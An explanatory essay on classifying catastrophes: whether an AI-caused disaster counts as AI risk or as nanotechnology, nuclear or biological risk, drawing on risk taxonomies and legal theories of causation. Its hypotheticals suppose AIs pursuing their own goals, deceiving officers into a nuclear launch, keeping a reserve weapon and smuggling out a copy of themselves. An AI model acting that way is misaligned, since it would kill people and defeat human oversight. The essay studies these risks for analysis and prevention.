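# Whether a catastrophe caused by an AI counts as AI risk or as the risk of the weapon or technology it uses

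## What is being classified, and why does it fit two categories?

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole tend to work from lists of dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids, runaway nanotechnology and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters estimate the probability of each, and funders and legislators decide how much attention each deserves. The entries overlap because some are means of killing, such as a virus, while AI is usually listed as something that might choose to kill or help a person to kill. It would need a virus or some other weapon to do so.

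Suppose an AI that runs a research laboratory comes to pursue a goal nobody gave it, and people stand in the way. The AI designs a bacterium-sized machine that feeds on organic matter and copies itself, makes a first batch with the laboratory's equipment, and releases it. Some weeks later, the machines have eaten most of the living world. One list of catastrophes would record this under AI, another under nanotechnology. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2002), includes an early list of ways humanity might end, and two of its entries could both cover this event. One is "badly programmed superintelligence", an AI whose makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe out humankind. The other is the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone maliciously releases self-replicating machines. Bostrom had a human culprit in mind for the nanotechnology entry, but the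 machines would do the same damage whoever released them.

Current work also differs on whether a virus designed by an AI counts as AI risk or biological risk. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named two threats with "extinction potential" this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI. The commission included the use of AI to create new biological weapons under malicious AI, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026), and listed naturally occurring pandemics separately. Seven weeks earlier, *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) had put engineered weapons under biological risk, together with natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, and had given AI no heading of its own.

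### The terms

The usual rough threshold for a catastrophe in this field, given by Jehn and colleagues, is the death of at least a tenth of the world's people within months or years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might conceivably kill a tenth of humanity through famine, but Bostrom would not count it as existential because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. His own definition refers to the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than of humans. This difference matters for AI in particular because, if a machine killed everyone and survived, some Earth-originating intelligence would, on a literal reading, remain.

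A risk is the chance that such an event happens. None has happened yet, so people have to classify imagined cases instead of investigating real ones. Bostrom treats the probabilities as the best estimates people can make with present knowledge. Whatever probability someone gives to the laboratory disaster is added to the total for AI, for nanotechnology, or for both.

A pathway is the physical means by which a catastrophe kills or disables people, such as a pathogen, nuclear weapons, or self-replicating machines. An AI is rarely a pathway itself. It can trigger a nuclear launch or design a virus, but it is the warheads or the virus that kill people.

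Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of goals that its makers and users did not intend. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines both more narrowly, by reference to the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and in misuse, a user tells it to cause such harm. Neither of these definitions covers a developer who builds an AI to kill people, which is plainly misuse under the broader definition.

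Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to turn on people of its own accord, but more useful to a user who wants to kill them.

### Three pathways

Grey goo is an imagined disaster in which self-replicating machines consume the living world to make copies of themselves. The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the word "nanotechnology" to the public. He used the word to mean building things to atomic precision with tiny machines, and he imagined that some of these machines could build more of their own kind. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his warning that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could out-compete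 real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". It could happen that quickly because the number of machines would keep doubling. If one machine and all its descendants each made a copy every hour, there would be about a million machines after 20 hours and a billion after 30. After 90 hours there would be about 10<sup>27</sup>, if raw materials and energy didn't run out.

A tiny replicator that could survive in the open would need five abilities, according to a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. It would have to move around, shield itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell, carry its own blueprints and the computers to read them, break down whatever it found into simple feedstock, and turn the feedstock into new machines. A factory that makes useful goods needs tiny fabricators, but they can be inert once they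 leave the building. The Center therefore saw no risk that anyone would create grey goo by accident, though someone might still combine the five abilities on purpose.

Drexler came to hold much the same view. Factories without self-replicating parts are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator would require. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he accepted that physical law does not forbid it. He also regretted the name and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice.

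Whether grey goo could start by accident affects how it is classified. In the 1986 warning, a slip could start it. If the machines would take long and deliberate work to build, someone would have to want the result, and an AI with a strange goal is one of the few candidates. The funder Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible at all, and people disagree about whether grey goo is a danger without a very capable AI behind it.

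Nuclear war is far less speculative, since the weapons exist. It kills first by blast, burns and radiation, but the larger toll might come from nuclear winter, a cooling of the climate by smoke. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the steps. Warheads set cities alight, and the fires may merge into firestorms that drive soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, dimming the sun and cooling the land. Harvests may then fail in countries that took no part in the war. Each step is uncertain, and the uncertainties accumulate. Many older studies assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of large warheads, more than today's stockpiles would allow, while the largest scenario in the 2025 study has 2,000.

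In the abstract of the *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), given at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Brian Toon says explosions in a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. He thinks environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, so most victims might die of hunger. Jehn and colleagues group nuclear winter with volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts because all three block sunlight and ruin crops. The warhead, the smoke or the failed harvest could each be called the means, but it is simplest to name the pathway after the weapon.

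An engineered pandemic begins with a pathogen that someone has altered or designed. Jehn and colleagues estimate that a biological catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and more as hospitals, supply chains and farms fail. AI is relevant because models trained on biological data can increasingly predict results that used to take long laboratory work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* warns that an ability that helps design a medicine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

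### Five cases

AI can be involved with a weapon or technology in several ways, and some make the resulting catastrophe harder to classify than others. Five hypothetical cases cover the main ways.

1. The replicator case: an AI with a goal of its own designs self-replicating machines, builds the first of them and releases them. This is the laboratory disaster.
2. The launch case: an AI with a goal of its own brings about a nuclear launch, perhaps by deceiving officers or by breaking into a command system. It uses warheads that states built for their own reasons.
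3. The pathogen case: a person who wants to kill a great many people has an AI design a pathogen, and then releases it. The AI does as the person asks.
4. The false-alarm case: an AI that interprets early-warning sensors mistakes harmless signals for incoming missiles. Officers believe the warning and launch. Neither they nor the AI set out to start a war.
5. The rivalry case: two nuclear-armed states compete to build the strongest AI, and each fears that the other will soon have a decisive advantage. A crisis that they would otherwise have settled ends in a nuclear exchange. No AI takes part in the decision.

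Nuclear weapons do the damage in three of the five cases, but the AI's role shrinks from plotting the launch, to misreading a signal, to being what the rivals compete for. Shah and colleagues have a term for each kind of role. The replicator and launch cases are misalignment, and the pathogen case is misuse. The false-alarm case comes closest to what they call a mistake, in which the AI causes harm without realising it. The rivalry case is a structural risk, a harm that arises among many parties and that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behaviour or one AI system. They expect real events to mix these categories, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

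*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican in July 2026 warned of an "AI-nuke nexus" that was eroding human control over existential decisions, and urged governments to halt the arms races in both technologies. The Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) describes a study of global risks with one entry for weapons of mass destruction and another for the use of AI in military decision-making, and the false-alarm case would fit either.

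### Three rules and three questions

Classifying by agent assigns a catastrophe to whoever or whatever decided on it or started it. Classifying by means assigns it to the pathway that did the damage. Classifying by involvement assigns it to every category that played a necessary part, so one event may count more than once. The replicator case falls under AI by the first rule, nanotechnology by the second, and both by the third.

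People who argue about such cases can easily misunderstand each other, because "was it the AI?" may be a question about what caused the event, who is to blame, or where prevention works best. The answers can differ even in simple cases. When a burglar climbs in through an unlocked window, the burglar and the window both help explain the theft, but only the burglar is guilty, and the cheapest way to prevent another theft is to put a latch on the window.

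In the pathogen case, the murderer's decision, the AI's design and the biology of the virus all contribute to the deaths, and philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about how to pick one cause out of several. Blame falls on the person who released the virus and perhaps, in part, on the company whose AI supplied the design, but not on the virus. A company that sells synthetic DNA may be best placed to prevent the deaths even though it is not to blame for them, because a design is harmless until someone makes it, and DNA suppliers can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, warn that this screening has fallen behind what AI makes possible, and propose a research programme to improve it.

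In the false-alarm case, engineers, commanders and the officers on duty share the blame, and deciding who is most at fault would do little for safety. Bostrom observed in 2002, without reference to AI, that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war. More time to check a warning would help whether the mistake came from a faulty AI, a faulty radar or a tired officer.

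Shah and colleagues sort dangers by who has bad intent because they are looking for remedies, and measures against a malicious user differ from measures against a malicious AI. Their scheme is therefore meant for prevention and is a poor guide to who is to blame. Jehn and colleagues want to find out which parts of the world would cope best, so they sort dangers by the weapon or technology involved. For example, knowing who designed a virus gives no extra protection to an island that closes its borders against it.

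## How do existing lists of catastrophic risks handle the overlap?

The simplest lists give each danger one entry. Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters on his list roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life. The first six were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered pathogen, and accidental grey goo.

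The replicator case, in which an AI builds and releases self-replicating machines, fits most naturally under superintelligence. Bostrom had a human culprit in mind for his pathogen entry too, a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". The superintelligence entry involves no weapon. In his example, an AI told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Another entry also supports this classification. It concerns an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer, which makes itself more and more intelligent and takes over the world. Bostrom mentions that the upload might perfect nanotechnological designs, but he still named the entry after the upload.

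An AI that tricked officers into launching nuclear missiles would be harder to place. Bostrom's nuclear entry is about the size of the arsenals and whether anyone would survive, so it would apply whoever gave the order. The case would also fit his superintelligence entry, but only if the AI were superintelligent and not just a skilled liar.

Bostrom tends to name an entry after the weapon when a person causes the disaster, but after the machine when a machine does. That may be because people have always been around to misuse things, so naming them would add little. Mixing the two causes trouble for one method he suggests for estimating humanity's prospects, which is to add up the probabilities of all the disasters and subtract the total from one. Anyone who entered the launch case under both the weapon and the machine would subtract its probability twice.

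### Describing a catastrophe by several features

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, describe each catastrophe by which vital system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. When a large asteroid hits, for example, the food system fails, dust in the atmosphere spreads the damage, and prevention fails because nobody could deflect the asteroid.

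In the replicator case, ecosystems and the food supply fail. The machines spread by copying themselves, perhaps with help from wind and water, and prevention fails because people let an AI run a laboratory without adequate checks. This describes the event fairly fully without having to choose between AI and nanotechnology. It also shows which remedies would work against several dangers. For example, other dangers besides nuclear war could block sunlight, so Avin and colleagues suggest that ways of producing food without sunlight deserve more attention than nuclear war alone would justify.

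The overlap returns when they apply the scheme to eight scenarios, which include "weaponised artificial intelligence", "bioengineered pathogen" and "nuclear war". A virus designed by an AI could belong to either of the first two, and somebody has to choose between them before filling in the features. They also leave failures of prevention out of their table, because these would split each scenario into many smaller ones. For instance, a pandemic that starts because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases differs from one that starts with a laboratory leak. But the way prevention failed is the feature most likely to show what part an AI played in the event.

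Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, also use three features, one for each stage at which people might stop an extinction, and deliberately ignore the physical process involved.

- Origin is how the damage starts. When only a few people are involved, the risk is "unseen" if they did not foresee the harm, an "accident" if they foresaw it as a possibility but did not intend it, and "malicious" if they intended it.
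- Scaling is how the damage becomes global. It may happen in a few large steps ("leverage"), as when a handful of people can launch an arsenal, or in many small ones ("cascading"), as in an epidemic.
- Endgame is how the damage reaches everyone. People may carry it with them ("vector"), the environment may stop supporting human life ("habitat"), or someone may deliberately pursue the survivors ("agency").

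The paper's own AI example is a system that improves itself unexpectedly and kills people to stop them interfering. The paper classes this as unseen, leverage and agency, and a terrorist's engineered pandemic as malicious, cascading and vector. The replicator case is also unseen, but its scaling is cascading because the machines multiply through many rounds of copying, and its endgame is habitat if the last survivors starve on a stripped planet. The choice of weapon therefore changes two of the three classes, even though none of the three features is the type of weapon.

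The origin class depends on what people knew and wanted, not on the AI's goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed their AI example as "unseen" because nobody in 2020 knew of an algorithm that could behave that way. Google DeepMind has since published plans for preventing misalignment, so "accident" now seems the better class. But then a nuclear war that an AI deliberately starts gets the same description as one that starts because an AI misreads a sensor. Both are accidents that scale by leverage, and both end as habitat risks if nuclear winter causes human extinction, although the two AIs would need quite different repairs.

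The scheme works well for choosing where to intervene in a single scenario. The probability of extinction is c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 20%, the result is 1%. Halving any of the three lowers it to 0.5%, so it makes sense to target whichever is easiest to halve. The result is the same whether the scenario is called "AI" or "nanotechnology".

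A more recent scheme, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), does record who or what was responsible. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them in two ways. Its causal taxonomy gives each risk exactly one value for entity (human, AI or other), one for intent and one for timing. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains with 24 subdomains, and a risk may belong to more than one.

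The replicator case would be classified as AI, intentional and post-deployment. It counts as intentional because Slattery and colleagues use that word for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be the AI's own. The case fits the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It also fits "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which covers weapons development whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned AI or a malfunction. A third subdomain covers weapons and mass harm, but it comes under "Malicious actors & misuse" and suits the pathogen case better.

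Slattery and colleagues collected existing frameworks and attributed 42% of the risks in them to AI and 38% to humans. The remaining fifth were ambiguous or arose from people and AI together. The false-alarm case might well belong in that group, since the AI misreads the signal but the officers launch. Slattery and colleagues accept that their split between humans and AI simplifies such cases, and they have not yet tested whether independent users would sort new risks in the same way. Their percentages are shares of the entries in these frameworks, so they don't show how likely each kind of harm is.

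The repository includes only risks from AI, so adding an event to it doesn't require deciding whether the event also belongs on another list. A nuclear analyst could still count the launch case as nuclear risk, and neither list would show that the case was also on the other.

### Source, accelerator or risk factor

Other schemes sort catastrophes by what the AI contributes. The AI is the source if it sets out to do the damage. It is an accelerator if it makes a dangerous technology available sooner or to more people. It is a risk factor if it makes catastrophes from other sources more likely without being a catastrophe itself.

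*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) has a branch for each role and a smaller one for conflict between AI systems. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) The replicator and launch cases go under misaligned AI that seeks power, which is classed as a source of existential risk. The pathogen case goes under AI that worsens other sources of existential risk, where one of Clarke's examples is AI that makes pathogens easier to design. The next branch is for AI that worsens risk factors such as conflict, and it includes errors by automated military systems that cause rapid escalation. The false-alarm case seems to fit there if the war is limited, but a war severe enough to cause extinction or permanent collapse would move it to the previous branch, because Clarke counts such a conflict among the other sources of existential risk.

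A commenter named Mauricio thought that dangerous technology made possible by AI clearly belonged among the risk factors. Clarke replied that the technology was meant as a direct source of catastrophe, as when a pathogen kills everyone, but admitted that the boundary was "fuzzy".

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, gives an argument that probability can't separate risks from risk factors at all. If a war makes a pandemic more likely, then learning that there has been a pandemic also makes it more likely that there has been a war. Suppose each has a 10% chance of happening and there is a 3% chance of both, rather than the 1% there would be if they were unrelated. Then the chance of a pandemic given a war is 30%, and so is the chance of a war given a pandemic, so these probabilities don't show which is the risk and which is the factor. In practice, the post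 suggests, people call whatever happened last the "risk". If a pandemic killed most people and a war then destroyed civilisation, the war would be the existential risk.

Applied strictly, that habit would count almost no catastrophes as AI catastrophes, since the virus or the warhead nearly always comes after the AI. A reply to the post gives a better account. People call something a risk factor relative to the problem they work on. Someone who works on biological policy treats war between great powers as an outside factor, and someone trying to prevent a nuclear war treats bioterrorism the same way. On this account, whether AI is a "mere" risk factor in the pathogen case depends on whether the speaker works on AI or on pandemics.

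Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use "risk factor" in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, which also covers anything that makes people less able to respond to a catastrophe. Their diagram links present and near-term AI to the established sources of existential risk, sometimes through intermediate effects such as worse relations between states and the spread of false information. One path runs from an AI arms race through international tension to a nuclear first strike, which is close to the rivalry case. Another runs directly from malicious use of AI to engineered pathogens.

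One of the sources on the right of the diagram is a future, human-level, unaligned AI, so AI appears at both ends. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think today's competition could make the danger from such an AI worse too, by rewarding developers who cut corners on safety. They class the replicator and launch cases, in effect, as risks from AI, and the pathogen and rivalry cases as biological and nuclear risks that AI has magnified. This division is workable, but a reader told only that AI was "a risk factor" could easily miss that they also treat it as a source of risk.

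*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts disasters by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI. An accumulative one builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, markets and trust, until some trigger causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. The trigger may be modest and need not involve AI. If it were a natural epidemic, the disaster would count as a pandemic on a list of pathways, but Kasirzadeh would count it as an AI catastrophe because AI had weakened society beforehand. The pathogen case doesn't fit either type well. It is abrupt, but the AI only has to be good at biology, not superintelligent, and the pathogen kills people without years of decay beforehand.

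Kasirzadeh also separates four meanings of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Some of the confusion in the lists comes from mixing the first two. In an entry for nuclear war, "risk" means the unwanted event, which is the war itself. In an entry for misaligned AI, it often means the cause of the event. The two entries can therefore describe the same disaster without contradicting each other.

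Some people count the acceleration of dangerous technology as AI risk. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) includes one argument about competent AI agents with bad goals and another about "catastrophic tools". The second argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them, so AI itself is an existential risk. A companion page, *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, gives molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues as examples. In a less obvious version of the argument on that page, a project to destroy the world would until now have needed many workers, and most people would refuse to help or would try to stop it, but AI could do the work instead.

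The argument's weakness is that it spreads responsibility very widely. AI Impacts acknowledges that many technologies speed up technological progress, and that AI might speed up defences as well. Electricity also speeds up weapons research, but hardly anyone lists it as an existential risk. Singling out AI requires showing that it helps attackers unusually much. The version about unwilling workers is an attempt to show this, but it includes no estimate of the size of the effect. AI Impacts also cautions that the ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios, so they shouldn't be added up as ten separate risks.

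In its profile *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says a cyberattack using AI is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by itself. The danger would "most likely run through another existential risk", for example if the attack released nuclear weapons or gave a group what it needed to make a bioweapon. If the AI in the launch case breaks into a command system, the catastrophe could be classed under AI, cyberattacks or nuclear war. 80,000 Hours treats the cyberattack as a route to another risk, but it classes bioweapons developed with AI as AI misuse, although AI would contribute to that harm through another weapon too.

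### Recording agent and means separately

If the overlap comes from mixing agents and weapons in one list, recording them separately could fix it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) partly does this. It describes six kinds of AI risk along seven dimensions, including who or what causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes from one agent or several. A separate diagram traces the steps from the hazard to the deaths.

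Two of the six risks show why this helps. Chin's entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lists humans as the responsible entity, and its example is a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon. The entry for sudden loss of control lists an AI as the responsible entity, and its example is a superintelligent AI that makes biological weapons and builds drones. The entries differ on only two of the seven dimensions, entity and intent. However, none of the dimensions records the weapon, which appears only in the name of the first risk and in the diagrams, so a search for everything involving a pathogen would miss sudden loss of control.

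A grid with the agent on one axis and the pathway on the other would fix this. The five cases fit into it easily, as do several other scenarios from the lists above.

| Who or what starts it | Self-replicating machines | Nuclear weapons | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with its own goal | Replicator case | Launch case | AI makes and releases a virus |
| A person who wants mass death | Malicious release of replicators | A commander launches without cause | Pathogen case |
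| Someone or something by mistake | Accidental grey goo | False-alarm case | Laboratory leak |
| States in conflict | Nanotechnology arms race ends in war | Rivalry case | Biological warfare |

The grid removes the dispute in the replicator and launch cases. People who disagree over whether to call the replicator case "AI risk" or "nanotechnology risk" can agree on its square, because the first label names the square's row and the second names its column.

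Recording the agent and the means helps much less with the other three cases. In the pathogen case, the agent is a person and the means is a virus, so the record omits the AI that designed the virus. The rivalry case gets the same entries as any other nuclear war, and the false-alarm case gets the same entries whether the fault lay in an AI or an old radar. The classification needs a third column for what the AI contributed, with source, accelerator, risk factor or nothing as the possible entries. The fuzzy boundary between accelerators and risk factors would then be a problem again, but a mistake there would affect one field rather than the whole classification.

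A more practical objection is that people often need a single label. A headline has room for one cause, and a ministry has to decide which office pays. 80,000 Hours compares problems to help readers choose a career, and that comparison needs a list rather than a grid. Even the papers that propose richer schemes don't use them to set priorities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't advise on how to divide money between risks, and Avin and colleagues warn that a measure that helps against many risks isn't automatically a priority, since cost, effectiveness and probability also matter.

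The objection is sound, but it matters more for some uses than others. An office that screens DNA orders can take responsibility for the whole pathogen column without needing to know who placed each order, and a laboratory that studies misalignment can take the top row. Their areas overlap in the square where an AI releases a virus, and a funder can ask whether each is leaving that square to the other. The objection is more serious for a ranking that puts "AI" above "pandemics", because it compares a row with a column that shares one of its squares. The grid shows this overlap but doesn't settle which risk the shared square should count toward.

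One reader of AI Impacts' list complained that a taxonomy of existential risks should at least show how its types differ in what people can do about them. By that test the rows are worth keeping, even for someone who cares only about pathogens. Chin finds places to intervene all along the path when a person makes a virus with AI's help, from limiting what biological design tools can do to making the pandemic less severe. Chin puts the measures against a superintelligent AI with the same virus mainly at the start, before anyone has built the AI.

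## Which of several causes counts as the cause?

If an AI releases a deadly virus, a grid can record the catastrophe under both "AI" and "pathogen", but a ranking that allows only one label can't. Both the AI and the virus caused the deaths, as did many other things, so asking which of the two was the cause doesn't settle which label to use.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill described the problem in the 1840s in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*. In his example, a man eats a dish and dies, and people call the dish the cause of his death. But someone with a different constitution, or the same man in better health, might have eaten it and lived. Mill thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". People single out the dish because eating it was an event that completed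 the set, while the man's constitution was there all along.

People single out one condition anyway, and Mill noticed that their choice depends on what they are talking about. If a man slips on a ladder and dies, we mention the slip and leave out his weight, which was just as necessary to his death. If a chairman's casting vote passes a law, we may call him the cause of everything the law does because we want to hold him responsible, although his vote counted for no more than anyone else's. We even treat an absence as a cause, as when we say the enemy surprised an army because the sentry had left his post, though his absence didn't create the enemy.

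Suppose a person has an AI design a virus and then releases it. A prosecutor would name that person as the cause, and a virologist might name the change that let the virus spread through the air, though the two could agree on every fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) separates three uses of the idea of a cause. Predicting an event requires the whole set of conditions. Explaining it means picking the conditions that best account for it, and assigning responsibility means looking for an agent whose action helps to explain it. A forecaster who estimates the chance of the replicator case, in which an AI builds and releases self-replicating machines, is predicting, and so needs the probability that the AI, the machines and the weak safeguards are all present together. Choosing one of them as "the" cause would not improve the estimate. That choice is needed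 only afterwards, to classify the estimate as AI risk or as the risk of the technology.

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought such choices were less capricious than Mill claimed. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argued that common sense, which judges often invoke, follows two main principles. People tend to pick out whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, and free and deliberate human acts, as causes. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018), Summers concludes that psychology experiments support both principles.

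People tend to call the unusual condition the cause. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped cigarette, but people blame the cigarette because oxygen is always there. In the launch case, where an AI with its own goal brings about a nuclear launch, the AI looks like the cause because the warheads have stood ready for decades and the scheming AI is new. This principle helps less in the replicator case, where the AI and the self-replicating machines are both unusual. What counts as unusual also changes over time. If scheming AIs became common, people might attribute a disaster to whoever left a weapon within reach of one.

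The principle about free acts easily settles the pathogen case, since a person chose to release the virus. The replicator case is harder because Hart and Honoré were writing about human choices. The search for a cause can stop at the AI if its choice counts as a free act, but otherwise it has to continue back to the people who put the AI in charge of a laboratory.

Naming the AI as the cause would not excuse those people, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that only people and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible. But they are often responsible for harm that something else caused, as when a dog bites someone and its owner has to pay.

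### Four tests

Four simple tests cover most of the ways people choose a cause.

- The nearest cause is the last link in the chain before the deaths.
- The but-for test counts something as a cause if the event would not have happened without it.
- The last free decision is the most recent choice that a person or an AI made knowingly, without compulsion or deception.
- The event that began the chain is the earliest change in the run of events that led to the deaths. Conditions that were already in place, such as existing arsenals, don't count as events.

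The table shows the result of each test in the five cases, assuming that an AI can make a free decision and that the AI in the replicator and launch cases has no second weapon. In the false-alarm case, an AI mistakes harmless signals for missiles and officers launch in response. In the rivalry case, two states racing to build the strongest AI end up in a nuclear war.

| Case | Nearest cause | But-for test | Last free decision | Event that began the chain |
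|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Self-replicating machines | The AI and the machines | The AI's release of the machines | The AI comes to pursue its goal |
| Launch | Nuclear weapons | The AI and the weapons | The AI's plot | The AI comes to pursue its goal |
| Pathogen | Pathogen | The person and the pathogen, and the AI if its help was essential | The person's release of the virus | The person decides to kill |
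| False-alarm | Nuclear weapons | The AI's mistake, the officers' launch and the weapons | The commanders' choice to rely on the AI | The AI misreads the signals |
| Rivalry | Nuclear weapons | The AI race, the launch order and the weapons | A leader's order to launch | The race to build the strongest AI |

The nearest-cause column amounts to classifying by means, but only because it treats the weapon as the nearest cause. The literal nearest cause of most deaths in a nuclear winter would be hunger, so the test needs a further rule for how far back to trace the causes. The test also gives the same answer whether an AI plotted the war, started it by mistake or took no part in it.

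The but-for test usually identifies several causes, so it leads to classifying by involvement. It also depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. In the rivalry case, the AI race passes the test because we assume the states would have settled the crisis without it. After a real war, historians might argue for decades about whether the states would have done so. In the pathogen case, the AI passes if the murderer could not have obtained such a deadly design without it. If the murderer was a skilled virologist and the AI saved a month's work, the AI probably fails.

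The but-for test also counts things as causes that nobody would take seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, so a child is born, who grows up to be a murderer. The victim would have lived if the doctor had been more careful, but the doctor isn't responsible for the murder. Some other criterion is needed to exclude the doctor.

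If the cause is the last free decision, the answer depends on how the AI gets its way. If the AI deceives the officers in the launch case, they don't know what they are doing, so their decision doesn't count and the cause is the AI's earlier decision. If the AI instead persuades a general to start the same war without lying, the general made the last free decision, and the war is no longer attributed to the AI. In the false-alarm case, the officers are mistaken and the AI never chooses to attack anyone. The last people who knew what they were choosing were the commanders who relied on the AI and kept missiles ready to launch on a warning. The rivalry case is less clear than the table suggests, since a leader who expected an attack within minutes might claim to have had no real choice.

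Of the four methods, only looking for the event that began the chain singles out AI in the rivalry case. Its weakness is that chains rarely have an obvious beginning. In the replicator case, the AI got its goal through training, which a company chose to do and investors paid for. The table starts with the goal because that is where things first went wrong, but someone who blames the industry's haste could reasonably start earlier.

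In the replicator and launch cases, the last free decision and the first event are both the AI's, so these are the strongest candidates for AI risk. In the other three cases, a person or a government makes the last free decision, and lists such as Bostrom's usually put those events under the weapon. Classifying strictly by agent would therefore put fewer catastrophes under AI than the phrase "AI risk" might suggest.

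### When the AI has a second weapon

Lawyers have long known that the but-for test can fail when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two hunters fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, the victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by this test neither hunter killed anyone. The test has a similar problem when someone takes a lethal dose of poison but an attacker stabs them to death before it works. The stabbing is plainly the cause of death, even though the poison would have killed them anyway.

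An AI could create the same problem by keeping a weapon in reserve. Suppose the AI in the replicator case has also made a virus, which it will release if the machines fail. The machines work, so the AI never releases the virus. Without the machines, the virus would have killed everyone, so the machines fail the but-for test even though they caused the deaths. The AI still passes, because nobody else would have released either weapon. Switching is when an agent turns to a second pathway because the first is blocked. The more easily an AI can switch, the less necessary any one of its weapons is.

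One reply is to describe the outcome more precisely. If the outcome is "machines kill humanity in March", it would not have happened without the machines, even if a virus would have killed everyone in April. But this makes the test too easy to pass, since whatever produced a detail becomes necessary once that detail is part of the description. It also adds details that don't matter to people who estimate existential risk. They want to know whether humanity will survive, and extinction by a virus a month later would be no better.

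The but-for test can also count the weapon as a cause but not the AI. Suppose an AI tricks officers into a nuclear launch, but the warning systems are so poor that a false alarm would have started the same war a week later. The war would then have happened without the AI, but not without the warheads. Because the test counts only causes that had no substitute, its result can depend on facts that have little to do with how the disaster happened.

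Hart and Honoré, and later the legal scholar Richard Wright, preferred a different test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. The AI's goal, the machines, their release and the lack of any defence were together enough to destroy the living world. Without the machines, or without the AI's decision to release them, the rest of the set would not have been enough, so both are causes. The virus is not a cause, because any set in which it killed people would have to include its release, which never happened.

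This gives the right answer about the reserve weapon. Critics object that we can say which conditions are "enough" only if we know reliable generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that few of these exist outside simple physical processes. How deceived officers will behave, for example, follows no settled pattern. The larger drawback for classification is that both the AI and the machines qualify as causes, so we still have to choose between them.

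The but-for test's verdict on the machines is odd but useful, because it shows that removing them would not have saved anyone. In practice this would be a matter of degree. If the reserve virus had a 70% chance of killing everyone, destroying the machines beforehand would have given humanity a 30% chance of survival. That chance matters to someone deciding whether to spend money on stopping the machines, however they define "cause".

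### How death certificates settle the question

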